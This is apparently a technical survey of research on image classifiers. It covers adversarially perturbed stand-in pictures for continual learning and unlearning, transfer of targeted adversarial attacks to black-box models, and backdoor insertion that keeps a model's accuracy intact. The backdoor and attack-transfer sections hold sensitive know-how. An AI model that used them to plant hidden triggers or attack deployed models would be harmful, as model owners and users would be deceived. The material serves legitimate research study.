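| Dataset (number of batches) | Old prototypes left alone | Corrected from ordinary pictures (SDC) | Corrected from perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (10) | 41.3 | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (10) | 26.6 | 27.2 | 32.3 |
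| 100 classes of ImageNet (10) | 45.9 | 43.7 | 47.6 |
| Bird species (10) | 38.5 | 41.6 | 58.0 |
| Car models (14) | 31.6 | 32.2 | 45.1 |

The gains were by far the largest for birds and cars. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may be part of the reason. But the stand-ins for an old species of bird were also pictures of birds, which need less changing to pass for that species than pictures of unrelated objects do.

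Perturbed pictures did better than a small store of real ones. On CIFAR-100, the method beat a classifier that kept 20 real pictures per class and recomputed its prototypes from them, and on Tiny ImageNet it beat one that kept 50. This is possible because an average over 20 pictures is noisy, while drift compensation starts from an average over all of a class's training pictures and only has to estimate how far that average has moved.

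The method works without a carefully tuned attack. On average, only 59% of the CIFAR-100 pictures reached their target class. Using five attack steps instead of three raised this to 69% without significantly changing accuracy, and ten steps lowered accuracy slightly, to 45.3%. With only 25 starting pictures per class, accuracy was still 44.0%. The procedure added about 3% to the computation needed for training.

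Errors can build up over many updates, because each corrected prototype becomes the target for the next correction. When Xu and Krawczyk compared methods on Tiny ImageNet in twenty batches, adversarial drift compensation finished at 18.1% and SDC at 26.3%. On CIFAR-100 in twenty batches, adversarial drift compensation still led, by 35.1% to 32.3%. The charity plans a single update, so the early cosine of 0.9 is more relevant to its case, although a narrow update on three hundred sheepdogs may move the features differently from a batch of new classes.

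### Training on the stand-ins

Those experiments used the perturbed pictures only to measure the drift, whereas the charity wants to train on them to prevent it. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) does this in the same continual-learning setting.

Before each new batch, the method picks 200 new pictures for every old class, again those closest to its prototype. At every training iteration, it perturbs a few of them using a frozen copy of the old network. It then runs the perturbed pictures through both the frozen network and the changing one, and penalises differences between their outputs for the old classes. The new pictures get the same penalty, plus an ordinary loss on their correct labels. Afterwards, it also corrects the prototypes by drift compensation.

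The table gives final accuracy in percent, with ten batches. The methods in the first three rows classify by nearest prototype, and the method in the last row uses an ordinary output layer.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 100 classes of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on new pictures only | 45.8 | 30.1 | 54.4 |
| The same, with drift compensation | 52.6 | 39.3 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial pseudo-replay | 56.3 | 42.1 | 61.0 |
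| All old pictures available | 78.7 | 65.7 | 85.4 |

Training on the stand-ins added 3 to 5 points to drift compensation. A classifier that also stores how widely each class spreads around its prototype added about 2 more, reaching 57.9%, 44.4% and 62.9%. All three results were still more than 20 points below training with the real old pictures. The network had to learn most of its classes after the first batch, which is a much bigger change than the charity has in mind, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat stand-ins as equivalent to the missing data.

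Honda also removed parts of the method one at a time, on the ImageNet classes:

| Extra pictures in training | Prototypes corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 57.9 |
| New pictures near each prototype, unperturbed | Yes | 56.6 |
| The same pictures, perturbed | Yes | 61.0 |
| The same pictures, perturbed | No | 56.9 |

The first row should be much the same as drift compensation alone, which scored 55.8% in the main comparison, so differences of a point or two may reflect settings more than method. The 4.4 points between the second and third rows are harder to dismiss. Showing the network the same pictures more often did nothing useful until the attack moved them towards the old classes. (The unperturbed pictures were already in the training set, so this says little about ordinary photographs of food, which would have been new to the network.)

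The last row matters more for whether the stand-ins hold. The network had trained on stand-ins for every old class, but its features for those classes still drifted enough that leaving the prototypes uncorrected lowered the score by 4 points. Distillation on perturbed pictures slows the drift but doesn't stop it. An ordinary output layer trains along with the features, so it can adapt to some of the drift, but the charity shouldn't assume that the features of real badgers will stay where they were.

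Honda adds random noise to each prototype before every attack, scaled to the typical spread of the real classes, so that the stand-ins don't all converge on one point. Removing the noise lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.0% to 59.8%. More variety in the starting pictures made no clear difference. By the last batch of CIFAR-100, 5,000 new pictures had to stand in for 90 old classes, so many of them served several classes at once, but limiting each picture to four classes changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

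When the network had already learned half of the classes before the updates began, the benefit was less consistent. On CIFAR-100 in eleven batches, pseudo-replay reached 63.7% and FeCAM, which freezes the features after the first batch, reached 62.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, FeCAM did better, reaching 53.5% to pseudo-replay's 48.6%. The charity should also consider freezing its features and retraining only the output layer, so that no feature can drift. This works only if the existing features already distinguish the sheepdogs from wolves, and the victim's mistake leaves that in doubt.

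### Keeping accuracy while unlearning

AMUN, the unlearning method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, perturbs the training images that the model has to forget, so it doesn't test external images. But it does show what happens to accuracy on real test data when a method relies heavily on adversarial examples to keep the model from changing too much.

For each picture the model should forget, AMUN runs untargeted PGD with a small $L_2$ budget and doubles the budget until the model's prediction changes. It then fine-tunes the model on the original pictures with their correct labels and on the perturbed copies with the model's wrong predictions as labels. A picture of a cat and its nearly identical copy now have different labels, which makes the model less certain about the original, as it would be about a picture it had never trained on.

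The standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for forgetting a random tenth of the training set with no access to the other nine tenths. The last column gives the score of an attack used to tell forgotten pictures from test pictures. A score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Model | Forgotten pictures (%) | Remaining training pictures (%) | Test pictures (%) | Attack score |
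|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 94.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 50.0 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on random wrong labels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Raising the loss on forgotten pictures | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 49.8 |

AMUN lost 2.7 points of test accuracy relative to retraining, and 2.4 points when forgetting half of the training set. The method in the last row made the model useless. The method in the third row kept its accuracy by barely changing the model, which still classified every forgotten picture correctly.

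The researchers summarise such results by averaging the absolute differences between each model's four figures and the retrained model's. This average gap was 1.9 for AMUN, but it doesn't measure agreement.

Half of AMUN's fine-tuning data consists of real pictures with correct labels, which presumably helps to preserve accuracy. The tests in which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left those out are closer to the charity's case, and they include a comparison that separates the perturbation from the label. It replaces AMUN's adversarial examples with four other sets:

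- the original picture with the adversarial example's wrong label;
- the original picture with some other wrong label;
- the perturbed picture with some other wrong label;
- a randomly perturbed picture, equally far from the original, with the adversarial example's wrong label.

All four did clearly more damage to test accuracy than the matched pairs, especially when the model trained on them alone. The wrong label does harm when the matching perturbation is missing, and the perturbation alone doesn't help. The random version shows that the direction of the change matters as well as its size, as expected from the linear model.

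This supports the charity's plan to keep only pictures that the victim really assigns to their label. It is also a reason not to perturb the charity's three hundred sheepdog photographs towards the other animals instead of collecting holiday photos. That would pair a sheepdog labelled "dog" with an almost identical one labelled "fox". AMUN uses pairs like this to make a model less certain, and the charity wants its model to become more certain about sheepdogs.

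### Made once or remade

The charity can perturb its ten thousand photos once, before fine-tuning, or perturb them again as the weights change. In AMUN, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared these two approaches by having a CIFAR-10 model forget 5,000 training pictures in five rounds of 1,000. In one version they made all the adversarial examples on the original model, and in the other they made each round's examples on the model as the previous rounds had left it. Making new examples each round worked slightly better, which the researchers attributed to small shifts in the decision boundary after each round. The examples made once still did better than every competing method. The comparison measured only how well the model forgot, not how well it preserved everything else.

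A bound in the same work suggests when old examples remain useful. It limits how far the weights after one step of AMUN can be from those of a retrained model, and it is tighter if the adversarial example would also fool the retrained model. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of deep networks. The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) adds that adversarial examples carry over better between smooth models, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. If that applies to successive versions of one model, a smooth victim's stand-ins should stay useful longer during fine-tuning.

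Remaking the pictures on the current weights can fail to preserve old behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning has already damaged the victim's representation of badgers. PGD on the damaged model will produce teapots that the model labels "badger" with high confidence. The loss on them is then close to zero, so training on them does almost nothing to restore the old behaviour. This didn't matter in AMUN's five rounds, because each round's result was a legitimate new starting point. The charity's reference is the original victim, so the pictures and labels should both come from a frozen copy of it.

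Honda remakes the pictures at every iteration, but always on the frozen old network, so they don't follow the changing weights. The main purpose of remaking them is to save storage, since the method then keeps only a list of which pictures to use and how to crop and recolour them. For 90 classes, that list takes about 1.2 megabytes, where the perturbed pictures would take over 10 gigabytes. Remaking them also lets the noise in the targets differ each time. But it is slower, taking 31.0 hours on the ImageNet classes against 13.5 for drift compensation alone. The charity has no reason to save a few gigabytes, so it could make several versions of each photo in advance and get most of the same variety.

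Another option, which none of these studies tests, is to perturb photos using the current weights and label them with the frozen copy of the original model. The labels would record the original behaviour, and the changed model would be confident about the perturbed photos, so training would correct it wherever its answers differ from the frozen copy's.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, use stand-ins made once in a way that prevents their outputs from changing. They want a model to forget a whole class when they have only that class's pictures. They perturb those pictures into the other classes with PGD, run about 100 per class through the original network, and record the input vectors that reach each layer. They then allow only weight changes that have no effect on those vectors. If a layer multiplies an input $r$ by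 weights $W$, a change $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\, r = 0$ gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,r = W r,$$

so the layer's output for that stand-in stays the same. If this is true at every layer, so does the network's answer. Real pictures of the other classes have the same protection to the extent that their input vectors are combinations of the stand-ins'.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, while accuracy on the remaining classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. The researchers credit the rise to a separate step that chooses helpful labels for the forgotten pictures, so it's unclear from these figures how much the stand-ins contributed. The charity also has too many stand-ins to protect them all. Twenty animals with 100 stand-ins each give 2,000 vectors, but a layer with 512 inputs has only 512 independent directions. Protecting all 512 would prevent any change to the layer,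 including the one for sheepdogs, so the charity would have to protect only the strongest directions.

### How close the pictures were to the task

All of these studies started from pictures much closer to the original task than holiday photos are to wildlife. AMUN used pictures from the model's own training set, and Chen and colleagues perturbed pictures from one of the model's classes. The continual-learning studies used new classes from the same dataset, in the same format and often of the same general kind. The charity's equivalent would be photographs from its own cameras of animals that aren't on the list.

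How different the original picture is from a badger could matter even if PGD brings its final features exactly to the badger prototype. A teapot and a badger can have the same final features but very different activations in earlier layers, so fine-tuning those layers may move their final features in different directions. A picture of another animal probably shares more of the badger's earlier activations, so its final features should stay close to the badger's for longer. If so, the cosine of 0.9 is an optimistic estimate for unrelated pictures.

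Researchers could check this by repeating Goswami and colleagues' drift test, starting from photographs of food. If the cosine stayed near 0.9, the perturbation alone would be enough to tie a picture to its class. A drop to around SDC's 0.15 would mean that the tracking had depended mostly on the resemblance between old and new classes, and the charity would do better to start with photographs of animals.

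## When the victim's own weights are not available

Suppose the contractor keeps the weights and gives the charity only a web page that accepts a photograph and returns the name of an animal. The contractor will also fine-tune the classifier on any labelled pictures the charity sends. The charity can't compute the victim's gradients, so it has to run PGD on a surrogate model, such as a public ImageNet classifier, and hope the victim assigns the perturbed pictures to the same classes as the surrogate does. A perturbation computed on one model transfers if it also works on another.

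Research on transfer mostly measures how often perturbed pictures fool a second model. The charity needs a set of such pictures that will train a model to behave like the victim, or keep the victim behaving as it does. A set can fail at this even if nearly every picture in it fools the victim.

### Reaching the same wrong answer

Suppose the victim gives a photograph of a fox logits of 3 for fox, 2.5 for dog and 0 for badger. PGD on the surrogate model changes the picture until the surrogate confidently classifies it as a badger. The two models have learned partly different features, so the same change might raise the victim's badger logit by only 2 and lower its fox logit by 1. The victim's logits are then 2 for fox, 2.5 for dog and 2 for badger, and it classifies the picture as a dog. This would be a success for an untargeted attack, but the charity needs a targeted one, which fails here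 because the badger logit does not exceed all the others.

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues measured both kinds of success on the same pictures, in an unusually hard setting where the surrogate and victim had no class in common. They merged 150 ImageNet classes into 30 groups, such as "big cat" and "beetle", and trained surrogates on 15 groups and victims on the other 15. To target a class that the surrogate lacked, they ran the surrogate's training pictures through the victim and looked for a surrogate class that the victim often classified as the target. For example, a victim without a class for small vehicles tends to classify them as large vehicles, so to get the label "large vehicle" from the victim, the attack moves pictures towards "small vehicle" on the surrogate.

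The table shows the percentage of pictures that fooled the victim at a budget of 16/255, averaged over six victims.

| Victim's target class | Class used on the surrogate | Any wrong answer | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Snake | Lizard | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| Spider | Insect | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Monkey | Weasel family | 63.4 | 13.7 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9 | 2.1 |

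In the last row, the attack fooled the victim on 60% of pictures but made it predict the target class on only 2%, although the victim often classified clean pictures of boats as large vehicles. A strong match between classes on clean pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that a targeted attack will transfer. Success also depended on the starting picture. Attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of pictures of monkeys and 32% of pictures of clothing.

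These results come from an attack that moves the surrogate's intermediate features towards the chosen class. In the first row, an attack on the surrogate's final outputs reached the target only 6.2% of the time. The final layers depend most on the surrogate's own list of classes, which the victim doesn't share.

### Shared classes and shared data

A public classifier that already has a badger class should be a better surrogate than one without, and Inkawhich and colleagues provide a rough test of this. They used ImageNet surrogates to attack classifiers of places, with eight target classes that both models had and twelve for which ImageNet had only a near equivalent. Targeted success averaged about 44% for the shared classes and 26% for the others, but varied widely within each group. Among the shared classes, it was 80.8% for shoe shops and 20.9% for barns. Among the others, "campsite",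 attacked through ImageNet's "mountain tent", reached 59.5%.

Partial overlap is less predictable. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), Richards, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same architecture, varied how many classes and training pictures they shared, and measured how far attacks on one model lowered the other's accuracy. The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and the attack's success.

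| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the numbers that aren't positive, though one would expect all of them to be. Their attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the results may be weak evidence about fainter, targeted perturbations. A more useful finding for the charity is that success varied more between repeated runs when the models shared few classes. The researchers removed most of the effect of class overlap by hiding a random selection of the surrogate's logits many times at each step and averaging the resulting perturbations, so that the attack couldn't depend on any one class.

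### Architecture

In a follow-up to their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled those normally trained models. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on real pictures after training on the perturbed set were also fooled more often. The pattern also appeared when they counted only attacks that produced the chosen class.

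Their explanation is that some architectures tend to learn the same non-robust features as a ResNet-50, so perturbations that alter those features both fool a network with such an architecture and are useful for training it. The result covers only five architectures, but it fits Nakkiran's finding that new networks learned almost nothing from perturbations built not to transfer. Transfer rates therefore matter to the charity even though its aim is training. A surrogate whose perturbations rarely fool the victim probably relies on different features, and pictures made with it would contain few of the features the victim uses.

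An attack's success rate can vary widely between architectures even when all the models have the same training data. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares several existing attacks that used an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The strongest of those that perturb each picture separately reached the target class on 94.5% of pictures for DenseNets, 82.2% for ResNets and 78.6% for VGG networks, all of which are convolutional. It reached only 26.5% and 33.9% on two kinds of transformer, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The charity may not know which architecture the contractor used, but it can send the victim a few hundred pictures perturbed using each of several surrogates and count how many the victim assigns to the target class.

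### Attacks that never use the victim's data

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) points out that several earlier targeted attacks "across datasets" started from unrelated pictures but computed the perturbations with a classifier trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. That is a problem for anyone who, like the charity, has no such classifier.

Their own method, CD-MTA, trains a generator, a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. The generator receives the picture to change and one example picture of the target class. Training uses only ImageNet and an ImageNet classifier, and moves the perturbed picture $x'$ towards the example $x_t$ in one of the classifier's middle layers, whose output is $f_l$:

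$$L = 1 - \cos\big(f_l(x'),\, f_l(x_t)\big).$$

A second loss makes the generator's own encoder recover the example's features from the perturbed picture. Neither loss uses class labels, so the generator can target classes it never trained on. The charity would need only one photograph of each animal, which is much easier to find than a training set. Middle layers worked best in the tests. Earlier layers hadn't yet separated the relevant features, and later ones were too closely tied to ImageNet's classes.

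The table gives the percentage of pictures that the victim classified as their target class, averaged over all classes. The attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. CGNC is an earlier generator that takes a text description of the target.

| Victim's task | CGNC | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Types of aircraft | 1.7 | 13.4 |
| Car models | 0.6 | 8.9 |
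| CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| House numbers | 9.9 | 19.3 |

With ten classes, an attack that ignored its target would still hit it about a tenth of the time. CD-MTA was barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on STL-10. It did beat chance on birds, aircraft and cars, where many more classes make a chance hit less likely, but its best result against any victim was 21.1%. At that rate, if the charity aimed 500 holiday photos at "badger", the victim would classify about 105 of them as badgers.

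Xu and colleagues report much higher rates for their own attack, UnivIntruder. Its surrogate is CLIP, a public model trained on captioned pictures that turns both images and text into vectors in the same space. The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes and some public pictures from outside the victim's dataset. For each target class, UnivIntruder computes one universal perturbation. If the starting picture $x$ shows a teapot and the target is "badger", it compares two changes,

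$$D_x = E_I(x') - E_I(x), \qquad D_t = E_T(\text{badger}) - E_T(\text{teapot}),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's vectors for images and text. The optimiser makes $D_x$ point in the same direction as $D_t$, and away from the corresponding directions for the victim's other classes. Subtracting the original picture's vector removes much of what is peculiar to that picture, such as a blue tint. During optimisation, random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and blanked-out patches keep the perturbation from depending on fine details of CLIP.

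At a budget of 32/255, the perturbations made victims predict the target class on an average of 96.5% of test pictures for CIFAR-10, 94.5% for CIFAR-100, more than 85% for Caltech-101 and 67.1% for ImageNet. These averages cover many victims but only one target class per dataset: ship, bicycle, hen and barrel. Five other CIFAR-10 targets gave averages between 90% and 98%. Halving the budget to 16/255 lowered success on CIFAR-10 to 71.1%.

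Even that is about six times CD-MTA's rate on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Part of the difference probably comes from CLIP, which was trained on billions of captioned pictures and so gives the attacker information about the victim's classes, such as ships, without the victim's data. UnivIntruder also optimises each target separately, whereas CD-MTA's generator has to handle any target from a single example. The method matters too, because three existing attacks that used CLIP as the surrogate averaged at most 28.2% on ImageNet, against 69.7% for UnivIntruder in the same comparison.

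CLIP has presumably learned about badgers too, so the charity's task should be one of the easier ones. For classes whose names CLIP doesn't recognize, Xu and colleagues replaced the text with as few as four example pictures per class and got success rates above 90%.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks computed on models trained to resist them transfer well to other models. They attacked four small ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested the perturbed pictures on eight larger architectures, again in both versions. The table shows the victims' remaining accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

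| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, and their advantage was by far the largest against victims that were also adversarially trained. The advantage held within convolutional networks, within transformers, and between the two families. A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained surrogate does not respond to many faint quirks in its input, so an attack has to change features that other models also use. The rows are easier to compare than the columns, because adversarially trained networks usually have lower accuracy to begin with.

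These attacks were untargeted, so the gain may not carry over to a chosen class. CD-MTA's results do agree with one cell of the table, since with ordinary surrogates it reached its targets less than 0.6% of the time on an ImageNet network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. If the contractor trained the victim adversarially, the charity should probably train its surrogate that way too.

However, adversarially trained models seem to be worse than ordinary ones for making training data. When Ilyas and colleagues used one to perturb images, new networks learned much less from the results than from images perturbed with an ordinary model. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' finding, because Ilyas and colleagues used a perturbation budget about a seventh as large per pixel value, which was usually too small to change the adversarially trained model's answer. A larger budget might produce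 images that transfer well and are also useful training data, but neither group tested that.

### From fooling the victim to copying it

None of these transfer studies trains a model on the transferred pictures. Ilyas and colleagues train models of different architectures on a perturbed set, but their pictures come from the task itself, and they measure accuracy rather than agreement with the model that produced the set. Frank and Davis train students on perturbed photographs of unrelated things, but they compute the perturbations on the teacher itself. These studies don't test the charity's case, which combines unrelated pictures with a separate surrogate model.

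The linear model shows how far apart fooling and copying can be. Take the victim with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a surrogate model that has the opposite sign for a tenth of them. A perturbation of 8/255 computed on the surrogate raises the victim's margin by

$$0.96 \times (0.9 - 0.1) \approx 0.77.$$

Unrelated pictures start with an average margin of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so about 97% of those aimed at "badger" end up as badgers for the victim. That would be an excellent transfer rate. But a classifier trained on these pictures and their target labels learns the pattern that PGD added, which comes from the surrogate's weights. The cosine between the new classifier's weights and the victim's is only about 0.8. If both boundaries run through the middle of the real data and the margins follow bell curves, the two models give the same answer on

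$$1 - \frac{\arccos(0.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.80$$

of real inputs, where guessing would give 0.5. Discarding the 3% of pictures that failed to fool the victim would hardly change this, because the remaining pictures still contain the surrogate's pattern.

Labels from the victim help much more. If the contractor's page returned probabilities, each picture would give the charity the victim's exact margin, which gives one linear equation in 3,073 unknowns (the weights and the bias). With 3,073 sufficiently varied pictures, the charity could solve for the victim's weights and bias exactly, whether or not any perturbation had transferred. This calculation isn't possible for deep networks, but the same reasoning suggests putting effort into the labels first and using perturbation to spread the pictures over the classes.

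The web page returns only a name, and the charity should use that name as the label even when it isn't the target. But at a transfer rate of 21%, most of the pictures would get a label other than their target, and some animals might have hardly any pictures.

Queries to the victim model can also improve the perturbations. In one test by Inkawhich and colleagues, the success rate was 24% with transfer alone, 30% with queries alone, and 81% with transfer plus up to 1,000 queries per picture. Ten thousand photos could therefore require millions of queries, which a contractor might reasonably object to.

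If the charity couldn't query the victim at all, it would gain little by training a copy on a surrogate set. At best, the copy would recognize badgers as well as the surrogate model does, and the charity could use that model directly. If the contractor was still willing to fine-tune the victim, the set might preserve the victim's accuracy on its old classes, but the charity would be sending labels it couldn't check. UnivIntruder's transfer rates make it a tempting way to build a set for fine-tuning, despite the drawbacks of giving every "badger" the same pattern.

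Researchers could test this directly using photographs of food and a victim model whose training data they have hidden from themselves. They would use an ImageNet classifier or CLIP to perturb the photographs towards target labels. They would then train one network on the perturbed photographs with the target labels and another on the same photographs with the victim's predictions, and measure how often each network's predictions match the victim's on real pictures. The unperturbed photographs, labelled by the victim, would again serve as the control.

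## Inserting new behaviour while keeping the old

Once the charity has the victim's weights again, it can train on both of its sets of pictures: the perturbed holiday photos, which represent the old behaviour, and the three hundred sheepdog pictures, which teach the new one. A brief search turned up no study that perturbs unrelated pictures towards chosen classes and then uses them to preserve a model's old behaviour while it learns something else. Honda's continual-learning experiments come closest, but their starting pictures came from the same datasets as the missing ones. Several backdoor researchers have changed a model using pictures that had little to do with its task, but they didn't perturb those pictures towards the old classes. Their results show how well ordinary pictures work, and perturbed ones would have to work better to justify the extra effort.

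### One loss with two terms

Let $\theta_0$ be the victim's original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ the weights in training. $S$ is the surrogate set and $N$ the set of new examples with their labels. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x' \in S} H\big(p_{\theta_0}(x'),\, p_\theta(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(x,y) \in N} H\big(y,\, p_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy and $p_\theta(x)$ the model's output probabilities. The first term penalises any change in the outputs on the holiday photos, with the victim's full outputs as labels. The second teaches the model to label sheepdogs "dog", and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

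The first term has no effect until the answers on the holiday photos drift. A large $\lambda$ lets them drift further before the two terms balance, which lowers accuracy on the other animals. With a small $\lambda$, the victim barely changes and may keep labelling sheepdogs "wolf".

The choice of $\lambda$ matters in practice because training changes weights that all the classes share and stops long before it reaches the best solution. In principle it needn't matter. If none of the holiday photos shows a sheepdog, a flexible enough network could fit both sets, and then every positive $\lambda$ has the same best solution.

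The trade-off becomes unavoidable when the same pictures appear in both terms. Suppose the charity had no holiday photos and recorded the victim's outputs on the sheepdogs themselves. For a photo with old output $q$ and new label $y$, the loss is lowest when

$$p = \frac{q + \lambda y}{1 + \lambda}.$$

If the victim gave the photo 0.90 for wolf and 0.08 for dog, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the best possible output is 0.60 for wolf and 0.39 for dog, so even perfect training would leave the mistake in place. "Dog" gets the higher score only when $\lambda$ is above 0.82. Using separate pictures for the old behaviour removes this conflict.

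If the training program sums the losses instead of averaging them, the size of each set also acts as a weight. Ten thousand holiday photos would then count about 33 times as much as three hundred sheepdog images, before weighting by $\lambda$.

### What a success rate can hide

An experiment by Lv and colleagues shows that leaving out the first term can destroy a model's accuracy on its original task. They added a backdoor to two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network called VGG16, using only photographs of celebrities' faces. Their own loss has both terms. When they replaced it with the loss from BadNets, an earlier attack with no term for the victim's original outputs, triggered pictures produced the chosen class 99.95% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell to 0.1%, which the success rate alone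 would not reveal. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a model that gives the same answer to every picture would get that score.

A success rate also needs a baseline. Before the attack, 10.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures got the chosen label, "ship", about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The charity can take the sheepdog pictures it kept out of training and count how many the model labels "dog" before and after the change.

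The evaluation should measure accuracy on wolves separately. A model could learn to label sheepdogs correctly by labelling every wolf "dog" as well, and if the twenty animals are equally common in the test pictures, that would lower overall accuracy by at most five points.

### Holding the outputs steady with unrelated pictures

In their full method, Lv and colleagues stamp the trigger, such as a small coloured square, on some of the unrelated pictures and label these with the chosen class. The first term of the loss penalises differences between the original and changed models' logits on the unstamped pictures, and the second is computed on the stamped ones. None of the pictures has an adversarial perturbation.

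They also adjust $\lambda$ during training, because they found it hard to get both results with a fixed value. After each round they test the model on unrelated pictures that they kept out of training. If $P_{\text{keep}}$ is the average cosine between the two models' logits and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the success rate on stamped pictures, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + a\,(P_{\text{keep}} - P_{\text{new}}),$$

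where $a$ is a small constant. For example, if the logits still match with a cosine of 0.98 but only 60% of stamped pictures get the chosen label, $\lambda$ goes up. The table compares this with a fixed $\lambda$. Accuracy lost is in percentage points on the task's real test pictures, and success is the percentage of triggered real pictures that get the chosen label.

| Victim's task | Fixed λ: accuracy lost | Fixed λ: success | Adjusted λ: accuracy lost | Adjusted λ: success |
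|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 99.2 | 1.0 | 99.7 |
| Recognising faces | 14.0 | 93.4 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| Traffic signs | 10.7 | 98.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 |

On traffic signs, adjusting the weight reduced success somewhat but raised accuracy a lot, which is an expected trade-off. On the other two tasks it improved both, so the fixed weight wasn't just a different balance between them. A better fixed weight might have closed some of the gap.

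The pictures in these three tests differed in how closely they were related to the task. The face recogniser test used photographs of other people's faces. The CIFAR-10 test used pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, after the researchers had removed the overlap. The ImageNet test used faces, which have little to do with most of ImageNet's thousand classes of animals and objects, so it is much closer to the charity's situation.

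| Pictures used | ViT accuracy (%) | VGG16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80.56 | 70.52 |
| ImageNet's own | 80.54 | 70.47 |
| Faces | 79.74 | 69.87 |
| Collages of four faces | 80.22 | 70.16 |

Success was at least 99% in every case. The order of the rows means little, because the ViT's accuracy with single faces ranges from 78.6% to 80.2% across the paper's experiments. But losing at most two points with only faces is remarkable, and it makes perturbation look less necessary.

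It also seems to contradict Frank and Davis's poor results with aircraft photographs. The results probably differ because their student started from random weights, while the ImageNet models only had to retain what they had already learned.

The charity's training will probably change more of the network's old behaviour than teaching it to respond to a coloured square would. A coloured square in the corner resembles nothing in an ordinary photograph, so a network can learn to respond to it without changing much else. Sheepdogs look like wolves, which is presumably why the victim model confuses them, so training on sheepdogs is more likely to disrupt how it classifies similar animals.

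### Fewer pictures, fewer layers, more behaviours

Recording the outputs for a large set of pictures and training on them takes time, so Lv and colleagues first drop pictures that add little. They measure how similar two pictures are by multiplying the cosine similarity of their pixel values by that of the victim's logits. Within each batch, they repeatedly keep the picture least similar to the one they kept last. For the ViT, they cut 162,770 faces to about 3,300. Training time fell from 72 hours to 1.2 hours, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.6%, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

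If the charity used this filter, it should apply it after perturbing the photos. Before perturbation, the filter would treat two copies of a teapot photo as duplicates. After one is perturbed towards "badger" and the other towards "otter", they still have nearly the same pixels but different logits, so the filter would tend to keep both.

Changing fewer layers helped as well. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning nearly the whole network gave 88.5% accuracy and 94.3% success, while fine-tuning only the last group of layers gave 89.4% and 99.7%. This gives some support to freezing most of the layers in the charity's victim model.

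Adding several behaviours at once was much harder. Average success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.3% with one trigger to 90.4% with two, each for a different class, and 56.4% with three, while accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%. If the charity found mistakes on ten more breeds, it couldn't count on fixing them all at once without a greater loss of accuracy.

### Limiting the weights instead

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) protected old behaviour without the preserving term in *DBIA*, a backdoor attack on vision transformers. They stamped the same trigger on 2,000 unrelated pictures and gave them all the same label. They computed the trigger so that the transformer's attention, which determines how much each part of a picture influences the result, concentrates on the trigger and not on the background. Apart from the trigger, the pictures are not perturbed towards any class.

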